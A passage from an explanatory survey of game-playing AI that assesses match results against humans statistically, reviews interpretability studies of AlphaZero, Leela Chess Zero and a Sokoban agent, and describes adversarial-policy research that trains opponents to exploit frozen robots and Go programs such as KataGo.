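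Research on the simpler strategy game Generals.io has moved away from leagues and human data. The agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) started by imitating recorded games and used shaped rewards. Straka and colleagues dropped imitation, shaped rewards and the population of opponents, and their agent became the top-ranked player in one-on-one games. According to the project page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a simulator 10,000 times faster let the agent train on 260 billion steps. Each AlphaStar learner processed fewer, roughly 190 billion, although a step in Generals.io is far simpler. Because the newer agent had so much more experience than the earlier Generals.io agent, its success does not show that imitation and shaping were useless in the earlier one.

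Individual developers and small projects have since taken on games closer to StarCraft II. *Pluto*, released in 2026 as a test version, plays the original StarCraft with the Brood War expansion. According to its repository, a single network trained by self-play controls all three races, with no scripted play. A separate program chooses an opening based on which ones have previously beaten the same opponent. Users can edit these records to influence the choice without retraining the network. The repository includes no results or account of the training, so there is no evidence yet of how strong Pluto is or how closely it follows the chosen opening.

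In October 2026, a developer known as ToraxXx presented a Warcraft III agent trained on one desktop computer. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that the agent won 90% of its games against the built-in "insane" computer opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. The agent had also trained against the built-in opponent, whose income the system adjusted to keep the agent's win rate near 50%. The 90% win rate therefore measures how well the agent learned to beat a familiar opponent, and is only weak evidence of how it would do against a person or another trained agent.

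## Matches and public games against people

People bring habits and plans that self-play may never produce, so games against them test an agent on opponents from outside its training pool. The value of that test depends on who the opponents were, how many games they played and how much opportunity they had to study the agent.

| Event | Games | Opponents | Chance to study the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
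| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 5 | One champion | Little, because the program was not public |
| AlphaStar on Battle.net, 2019 | 30 per race for the final version | Players picked by the matchmaking system | Almost none, because the account was anonymous |
| OpenAI Five Arena, 2019 | 7,257 | Any team from the public | Four days of open play |
| KataGo against Shin Jin-seo, 2026 | 3 | One champion, with a head start | Years, because the program is public |

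### Show matches and their margins of error

Lee Sedol lost his first three games to AlphaGo in March 2016, won the fourth and lost the fifth. Fortune (2016) reported that Lee admitted underestimating the program but said it was not perfect. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, said AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game would help his team find weaknesses.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer at Stratego, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

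These matches are short, and a confidence interval shows how little a short match can establish. Suppose AlphaGo had the same probability p of beating Lee in every game. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p at which AlphaGo would win four or more games out of five only 2.5% of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.28

The upper end is the value at which it would win four or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

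1 − p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.995

On the Elo scale, this runs from about 160 points weaker than Lee to about 920 points stronger. The same calculation for other matches gives these intervals:

| Match | Games the agent won | 95% interval for its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 of 5 | 28–99.5% |
| AlphaGo against Ke Jie, 2017 | 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| AlphaGo Master against professionals online, 2017 | 60 of 60 | 94–100% |
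| OpenAI Five against OG, 2019 | 2 of 2 | 16–100% |
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer, without the draws | 15 of 16 | 70–99.8% |

The score against Lee does not by itself prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player. The 60 online games are much better evidence of superhuman strength, although a later version of the program played them. Ataraxos's match was also long enough to show that the two sides were not evenly matched.

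The calculation assumes that nothing changes between games, but people adapt. A player who loses the first game may try something different in the second, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest. A match against one champion or team also tests the agent against only one style of play.

### AlphaStar's anonymous games

Battle.net, the official online service for StarCraft II, rates players and matches them with opponents automatically, so DeepMind could not pick favourable opponents or maps. Vinyals and colleagues entered three versions of AlphaStar, each with a separate agent for every race.

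| Version | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human games only | 30 | Average rating of 3,699, in the top 16% of ranked players |
| After 27 days of league training | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days of league training | 30, starting from the previous version's rating | 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, on average in the top 0.15% |

The final version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest of the seven leagues, with all three races. About one in 670 ranked players was still above its average level. The overall result does not show the differences between matchups. Playing as Protoss, AlphaStar won all its games against Terran players, but Vinyals and colleagues caution that they have little data for each pairing. If the 30 Protoss games were split evenly among the three opposing races, AlphaStar won about ten games against Terran, which is compatible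 with a true win rate as low as 69%.

AlphaStar played from an anonymous account and received no information about who its opponents were. Because opponents could not prepare for it, the games were a good measure of its strength against ordinary competition but a poor test of its robustness. Vinyals and colleagues write that the conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". An opponent who noticed a strange habit in one game was unlikely to meet the same agent again and be able to exploit it.

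### OpenAI Five Arena

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that beating the world champions once does not prove that the agent broadly understands what human players can come up with. OpenAI let the public play against the agent from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently.

In four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of them (99.4%). Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that people abandoned. Berner and colleagues explain that players often left when they were losing, and sometimes right after an unfavourable selection of heroes, before the main game had begun. A few probably left for technical or personal reasons.

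Without the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0%. This probably understates its win rate, since many of the teams that left were losing, but the true figure can't be far from either percentage. More importantly, a team that leaves after the hero selection has not tested how the agent plays, so nearly half of the wins are weaker evidence of robustness than the rest.

Because 29 teams won 42 games, at least one team won more than once. This could mean that some teams found a weakness and used it again, or that a few strong teams played many games. Five wins from six attempts would be strong evidence of a repeatable weakness, but five wins from 500 would not. The total of 42 losses is consistent with either explanation.

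Teams also played only 2.3 games each on average, far too few to notice a pattern in the agent's behaviour, think of a way to exploit it and practise the attack. The four days of public play tested the agent against many more teams than the OG match did, but a typical team had no more chance than OG to learn its weaknesses.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap series against KataGo

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo two games to one. He started each game with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo made its first move.

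*“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026), a preview of the series, quotes Shin as saying that nobody can now beat AI in an even game. He thought a three-stone handicap would favour him and a two-stone handicap would give him a reasonable chance. Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. Shin received 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win, so he had good reason to play his best.

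KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The best available source on the hardware, an automatically written news summary, DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, lists four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which are consumer cards. AlphaGo's distributed version used 176 GPUs, but KataGo's newer networks make much better use of each one.

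| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won when Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reported that Shin lasted 245 moves in the first game. He changed his approach in game 2, choosing a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked, but he said afterwards that the pressure grew in the middle of the game and that at one point he thought he was going to lose. In game 3 he again avoided complicated fighting, and turned an attack that began on move 80 into a large territory.

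### What the two stones say about the gap

Black normally moves first in Go, and Korean rules give White 6.5 points in compensation. If moving first puts Black about 6.5 points ahead, moving second would put Black about 6.5 behind, so an extra turn is worth about 13. A player who starts with two stones on the board and White to move has the first move plus one extra turn, worth roughly 19.5 points. Published figures are slightly lower. 羊城晚报 puts the head start at about 17 points, and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a summary of Korean coverage, gives 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning at the start of game 3.

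Shin started with an 18.5-point lead. KataGo lost games 2 and 3, but Shin's winning margins imply that it made up about 14 points in game 2 and 7 in game 3. These figures are only a rough guide to the difference in strength, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to make the win safer.

KataGo learned to estimate winning chances from games against itself, so the 99% is an estimate of how often a player of KataGo's strength would win from Shin's position. Shin lost game 1 from a similar starting position.

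The series is consistent with a gap of around two stones between KataGo and the best human player under these conditions, but three games are too few to measure it precisely. The 95% interval for Shin's win rate runs from 9% to 99%, so two stones may have been too few for an even contest or more than he needed. The gap could also be larger if KataGo had more time to search. It is probably larger for most professionals, since KataGo won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against them, according to a Korean newspaper cited by 观察者网.

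KataGo's training may also have made the handicap harder to overcome. Its search evaluates moves against replies of roughly its own quality, so it is unlikely to choose a slightly worse move that a person would find much harder to answer. A program designed to set traps for weaker opponents might do better in handicap games, even if it were no stronger without a handicap.

Some headlines left out the two-stone handicap. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) called Shin the first human to break through KataGo's wall and mentioned the handicap only in its summary. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, also omitted it. A reader could easily conclude that the best human had overtaken the program, although Shin had ruled out winning on even terms.

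The series was possible partly because KataGo is open source. During a visit by Hassabis in April 2026, someone proposed a game between Shin and AlphaGo, but Google refused. Outsiders can test a public program whenever they like, but a company can retire its agent from play after a famous victory.

### Reaction time, action rate and access to data

In Go, fairness depends mainly on how much time and computing power each side gets. In real-time games, an agent may also win because it sees more or acts faster than its human opponents, in which case the win is weaker evidence of good strategy.

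Every time it acted, OpenAI Five received all the available information about the game as numbers, whereas a human player has to move around the map and click on units to find the same facts. The five copies of the network also received almost identical information, so the heroes did not need to exchange information. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second.

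Berner and colleagues reply that they took care to give the agent only information a human could obtain, and that it lacked a few small details people can see. They did not train it on screen images because they wanted to study strategy instead of vision, and because drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation required. They do not believe the differences in information introduced significant bias.

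This reply covers what the agent could know, but not how quickly and completely the agent could take in that information. A player who reads the health of every visible unit several times a second can judge more precisely whether to fight or retreat. The restriction to 17 heroes may also have helped the agent, since professionals were used to choosing from many more.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar's action rate and made it move a camera. Vinyals and colleagues argue that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, so an agent without those limits would be playing a different game. Even so, AlphaStar received a list of all the units it could observe, including those outside its camera view, whereas human players have to look at a unit or remember it. The list omitted some details of enemy units.

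DeepMind also measured the effect of the camera on agents trained only by imitation. These agents beat the game's built-in Elite opponent in 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it. The interface therefore made a difference, at least for a weaker agent against a computer opponent, but these figures don't show how many of AlphaStar's wins against people depended on the advantages it still had.

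### Typical strength and the worst case

Despite these problems, the evidence is convincing that these agents typically play at a high level. AlphaGo Master's 60 wins, AlphaStar's ratings and OpenAI Five's thousands of public games came from different games and different kinds of test, so lucky pairings or one champion's bad day would not explain them all. The results also show some generalisation, because the agents coped with human opponents they had not met in training.

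However, such games can miss a rare weakness. Suppose a plan always beats an agent, but only one player in 100 would use it without being told. In 30 ladder games against different players, the agent would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of meeting the plan at least once. Even then, the game would look like an ordinary loss.

Suppose only one team in 1,000 knew such a plan. In an event the size of OpenAI Five Arena, we would expect about three teams to use it. If each played twice, they would add six losses to more than 7,000 games. The agent's win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though anyone who learned the plan from them could win every time.

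How opponents prepare matters more than how many games they play. Professionals in South Korea train with KataGo more than with any other program, and Shin still considered an even game against it hopeless, which is good evidence that skilled conventional play will not beat KataGo. But amateurs have defeated superhuman Go programs without a handicap by copying an attack that another program discovered, and ordinary matches had not revealed that weakness.

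## Studies of game records and of the trained networks

Ratings and match scores measure how well an agent plays, but not what it has learned about the game. To study that, researchers have examined the moves agents play and the numbers inside their networks.

### Move 37

The best-known move by any of these agents is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that the move completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still cite it as an example of knowledge only a machine has.

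Superhuman play could come from sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning with familiar knowledge, or knowledge that people lack. Researchers can't distinguish these from the game record. AlphaGo combined its networks with a search, so move 37 may have come from calculating that one position rather than from a general idea that AlphaGo would apply elsewhere. It is also only one move, which people picked out because it was startling. Large numbers of games from different stages of training are better evidence of what an agent has learned.

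### Openings and unit choices during training

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps and saved copies of the network during training. They looked at which moves each copy ranked highest without search.

For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Standard openings then appeared quickly. By step 60,000, the combined share of the four main replies to 1.e4, the two-square advance of White's king's pawn, had risen from 20% to 80%. The network favoured other moves only briefly, such as the pawn move 2.d4 after 1.e4 e5, which it soon dropped for the knight move 2.Nf3.

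AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, whereas those of human players became more varied over time. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 4.32 bits for 20 equally likely moves. In three training runs, AlphaZero's entropy fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among seven or eight moves. In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when almost everyone opened with 1.e4, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. The human and AlphaZero values are hard to compare because AlphaZero's training games included random noise to keep them varied.

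Some of AlphaZero's preferences arose by chance. The table shows how it responded to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, in four training runs with different random seeds.

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Chess theorists rate the two moves about equally. Someone who studied only the second run might have concluded that AlphaZero's play had proved the Berlin better.

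Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared successive versions of AlphaZero by reading 100 games from each pairing before he saw the measurements. He found that the version from training step 16,000 lost material in bad exchanges, and that the version from step 32,000 misjudged attacks on the king. He also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To check this, the team ran 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The version from step 64,000 was stronger than the one from step 32,000 by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. This difference is too small to strongly support Kramnik's idea.

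In StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues counted the units that AlphaStar's Protoss agents built during league training. The mix kept changing, and the exploiters tried new combinations faster than the main agents. The team took this as a sign of diverse strategic progress. But the main agents earned rewards for following human build orders, so the counts don't show how much these agents discovered for themselves. An agent may also stop building a unit because its opponents have changed, even if it would still work well against other players.

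### Human Go since AlphaGo

Game records also show how human play has changed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another, which it calls *tension*. The researchers used KataGo to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, then added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how the predictions changed. Two groups of stones are linked if the same added stones tend to shift the predictions for both. The link counts for more if the groups are close together or have few free neighbouring points. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which grows when many areas are strongly linked at once.

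In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early Monte Carlo programs such as Crazy Stone, but only the timing supports this. All modern professionals have had access to AI, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with.

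It is still reasonable to think that AI had some influence. Tension falls steadily from beginners to experts, so a general improvement in skill should have lowered it. But the change doesn't look like simple copying of AI. Today's professionals play slightly closer to the previous move, and more often in contact with enemy stones, than professionals did before 2016, whereas programs in computer tournaments do the reverse.

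Random moves produce more tension than professional play does, so higher tension does not in itself mean better play. Human error rates rise through the late middlegame while the tournament programs' rates stay low, so professionals seem to enter complicated positions that they still find hard to handle. According to Cerioli and colleagues, earlier studies linked exposure to AI with better and more novel moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns.

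### How a linear probe works

A network processes a position in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* tests whether a simple formula can recover a particular fact from them:

1. Researchers choose a concept that a program can calculate for any position, such as how safe White's king is.
2. They run the network on many positions and record the activations at one layer.
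3. They fit a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the concept's value.
4. They test the formula on new positions.
5. They repeat the process with controls, such as a probe that sees only the raw board.

The formula has to be simple, because a more powerful one could work out the concept by itself. The usual score is

r² = 1 − Σ (true value − prediction)² / Σ (true value − average)²

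Suppose the true values in three positions are 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared distances of the true values from their average add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 0.5/8 = 0.94. A probe that always predicted the average would have an r² of 0.

### When chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues applied this method at every layer and at many stages of training. Each probe took 16,384 activations as input and was fitted with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. For numerical concepts, they fitted the probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. Many of the concepts came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8.

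From about step 32,000, around when standard openings appeared, many concepts became easier to recover. By step 64,000, Stockfish's overall score for a position could be recovered after ten layers with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results.

The team also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output over the course of its training, which included no human games. Material, the balance of pieces, became a useful predictor at about step 16,000, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from step 32,000. By step 128,000, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess textbooks.

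Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were difficult or impossible to recover from the network. A low score is hard to interpret, because the network may lack the concept or may represent it in a form that a simple formula can't capture. Other concepts, such as threats, were easiest to recover from early layers and harder to recover from later ones, possibly because the network uses them in intermediate calculations and then discards them.

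The team also examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for this capture, because Stockfish's search plays it out. AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for it without search.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A probe may also detect something that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's choice of move changes.

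### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people already know how to define. To find new ones, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines it had rejected. They looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separated the two at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. The method picks the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps the concept simple.

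The team used two tests to filter the candidate concepts found this way, and rejected more than 98% of them. The first test removed the 97.6% that could not be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions. The second removed 27.1% of the rest, because AlphaZero's own games did not account for them better than human games did.

The researchers also tested whether such directions affect play by shifting the network's activations towards the direction for a known strategic theme. The network then solved more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that it uses the information in these directions, at least for familiar themes.

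Four grandmasters then set out to learn some of the new concepts. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per set | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

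Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The improvement is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. The second set contained different puzzles, which may have been easier, and the players may have become better at guessing the kind of move AlphaZero plays.

In one successful case, the concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In an unsuccessful case, a player chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards, where AlphaZero chose to gain space rather than win back a pawn. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which suggests that they found it easier to recognise an idea than to trust it.

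### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero's network learns to predict the result of a search in one pass, and some look-ahead within the network would help it do this. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for such look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They studied the network with the search switched off. It still plays at a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess this way.

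Leela's network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit what it stores about one square. Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has a single best line of three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on what it stores about the square where the third move lands.

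The main test was *activation patching*:

1. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network.
2. They ran Leela on both the original and the altered position.
3. They ran it on the original again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
4. They measured how much less likely Leela was to choose the correct move.

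The researchers measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. They compared this with the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had altered. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

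They also found a route this information takes. In networks of this type, *attention heads* pass information between squares, and one head often passed it from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Cutting this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

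These interventions are strong evidence that Leela uses information about a future move. The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that Leela solves. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not determine whether Leela compares alternative lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested Leela on 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made Leela switch to the other, which suggests that it considers both. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak signs of the seventh. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved,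 and much less elsewhere.

Probes and interventions gave different results for the opponent's replies. Cruz's probes could recover information about these moves, but patching the squares where they landed had no significant direct effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. The network may use the information in a way that patching does not detect, or may not use it at all.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

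Leela learned from games played with search, so its look-ahead could be a compressed copy of a human-built planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that had no search and no model of its environment. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. Its network has a memory and processes each observation three times before the agent acts.

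For each square of the 8-by-8 grid, the researchers used linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes predicted both far better from the network's memory than from the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

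These routes improved with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes became more accurate at predicting what it would later do with each round of processing. In some levels the agent seemed to consider a short route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. Such examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and this evidence is weaker than the evidence that it has plans.

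To test whether the plans guide the agent, the team designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at the squares on the short route and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the team added random directions of similar size.

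| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Random control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent clearly uses this information, although the results of the controls varied widely between random directions. The researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so it may have worked partly like an invisible wall. But after the edit, the probes also showed a new route along the long path, as one would expect if the plan itself had changed.

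Signs of planning also appeared together during training, and versions of the agent whose plans were easier to recover gained more from extra computing time. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a second type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether agents generally learn to plan. The network's layout matches Sokoban's grid, which makes plans easier to store and find.

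### Correct solutions that the network overrides

A network can find the right move partway through its calculation and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. The study collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead on them. The same squares mattered, the same connection carried information, and probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

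About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a preference for safe play. They shifted the activations near the end of the network to make Leela put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let Leela solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

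The experiment shows that a preference for safety contributes to these failures. It is weaker evidence that this preference overrides a solution the network has already found, because the change also let the network solve about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network can do better on them even when it has no earlier solution to recover. The late layers also help in ordinary play. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the complete network was rated about 600 Elo points above the version that stopped one layer earlier.

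The training objective does not explain the failures. When the researchers ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average. Leela would have been trained to play that move if the positions had come up, but they probably never did. The caution that works in most games seems to have carried over to rare positions where it is wrong. Leela's full engine can recover the right move with enough search, but the final layer's preference delays this.

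Finding a concept or a plan inside a network doesn't prove that the network applies it in every position. Researchers choose the positions on which they test probes and interventions, and usually report averages. The mechanism may work only in certain types of position, as Cruz found, or another part of the network may outweigh it. In Go, a probe for whether groups of stones are safe could score very well on ordinary games without revealing that strong programs misjudge groups that form a ring.

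## Experiments with opponents trained to find weaknesses

Ordinary matches and probes can miss a rare weakness, so some researchers train a second agent to look for one. They freeze the agent under test, the *victim*, and reward the second agent, the *adversary*, for beating it. AlphaStar's league exploiters did a similar job during training, but a frozen victim cannot learn from its losses.

Freezing the victim also simplifies the problem. Because the victim never changes, it is effectively part of the adversary's environment. This turns the two-player game into a one-player game, which an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn to play.

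### A robot that wins lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The original self-play blocker won 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues used PPO to train a new blocker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, and rewarded it only for winning. The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

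To find out why, the team hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical one.

| Runner | Games won by the normal blocker | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Hiding the blocker from the runner made the runner do worse against a normal opponent but protected it almost completely against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes rather than by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls. The adversary had to find particular positions that disrupted the runner's network.

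The attack's success varied with the victim and the type of body. In sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls first, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a humanoid adversary has more influence over the victim's input, because 24 dimensions of that input describe the adversary's joints, compared with 15 for a four-legged adversary. A four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

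The team then retrained the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had. It tripped the runner instead of confusing it. The team took this as a sign that further rounds of retraining might help.

### Approximate best responses

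These robots were not skilled by human standards, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Go programs are a harder test. Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability, because that would require finding its best possible opponent, but a trained adversary gives a lower bound. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and an adversary wins 90% of its games with each colour, exploitability is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, out of a possible 1. A failed attack shows much less, because a better one may exist.

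Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call an opponent trained to find the weaknesses of another agent (the victim) an *approximate best response*. Their method resembles AlphaZero's, except that the search uses the victim's policy to choose the victim's moves. In games small enough for the true best response to be calculated, the method usually obtained about 95% or more of the possible gain.

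In poker, a lower bound on a program's weakness can be far below the true value. The method won 1.26 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold'em. An older method with built-in poker knowledge had won 4.02 big blinds per hand from the original Slumbot, after the method's developers restricted its choices in the early betting rounds. If the two versions were equally weak, the newer method won less than a third of what was possible.

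In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how their value functions learned. One version won 77% of the games between them but lost about 40% of its games against its adversary, compared with 20% for the other version. Choosing between the two by their head-to-head results would therefore have favoured the version that was easier to exploit.

The attack improved greatly when the adversary played first against AlphaZero using one simulation per move, and the number was then raised to 800. Timbers and colleagues reported a win rate of around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. They also estimate that this AlphaZero, which never played a person, was between the level of a top-300 professional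 and slightly better than any human. The results therefore left open whether an adversary could beat a program far above human level.

### How the attack on KataGo learns

Wang and colleagues answered that question using KataGo. Their adversary plays legal moves like any other player. The researchers could not see KataGo's weights, but they could run its network on any position. They trained the adversary using AlphaZero's training loop with three changes.

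The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it trains only on positions where it has the next move. If it also trained on KataGo's moves, it would learn to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it.

The adversary's search also differs from AlphaZero's, which models the opponent as playing the moves AlphaZero itself would choose. If a trap works only when the opponent ignores an obvious threat, a normal search gives the opponent a sensible reply and rejects the trap. The adversary's search takes the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, so if KataGo tends to ignore the threat, the search finds that the trap works. To save time, it uses the network without KataGo's own search, because simulating that search in full at each opponent move would multiply the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes.

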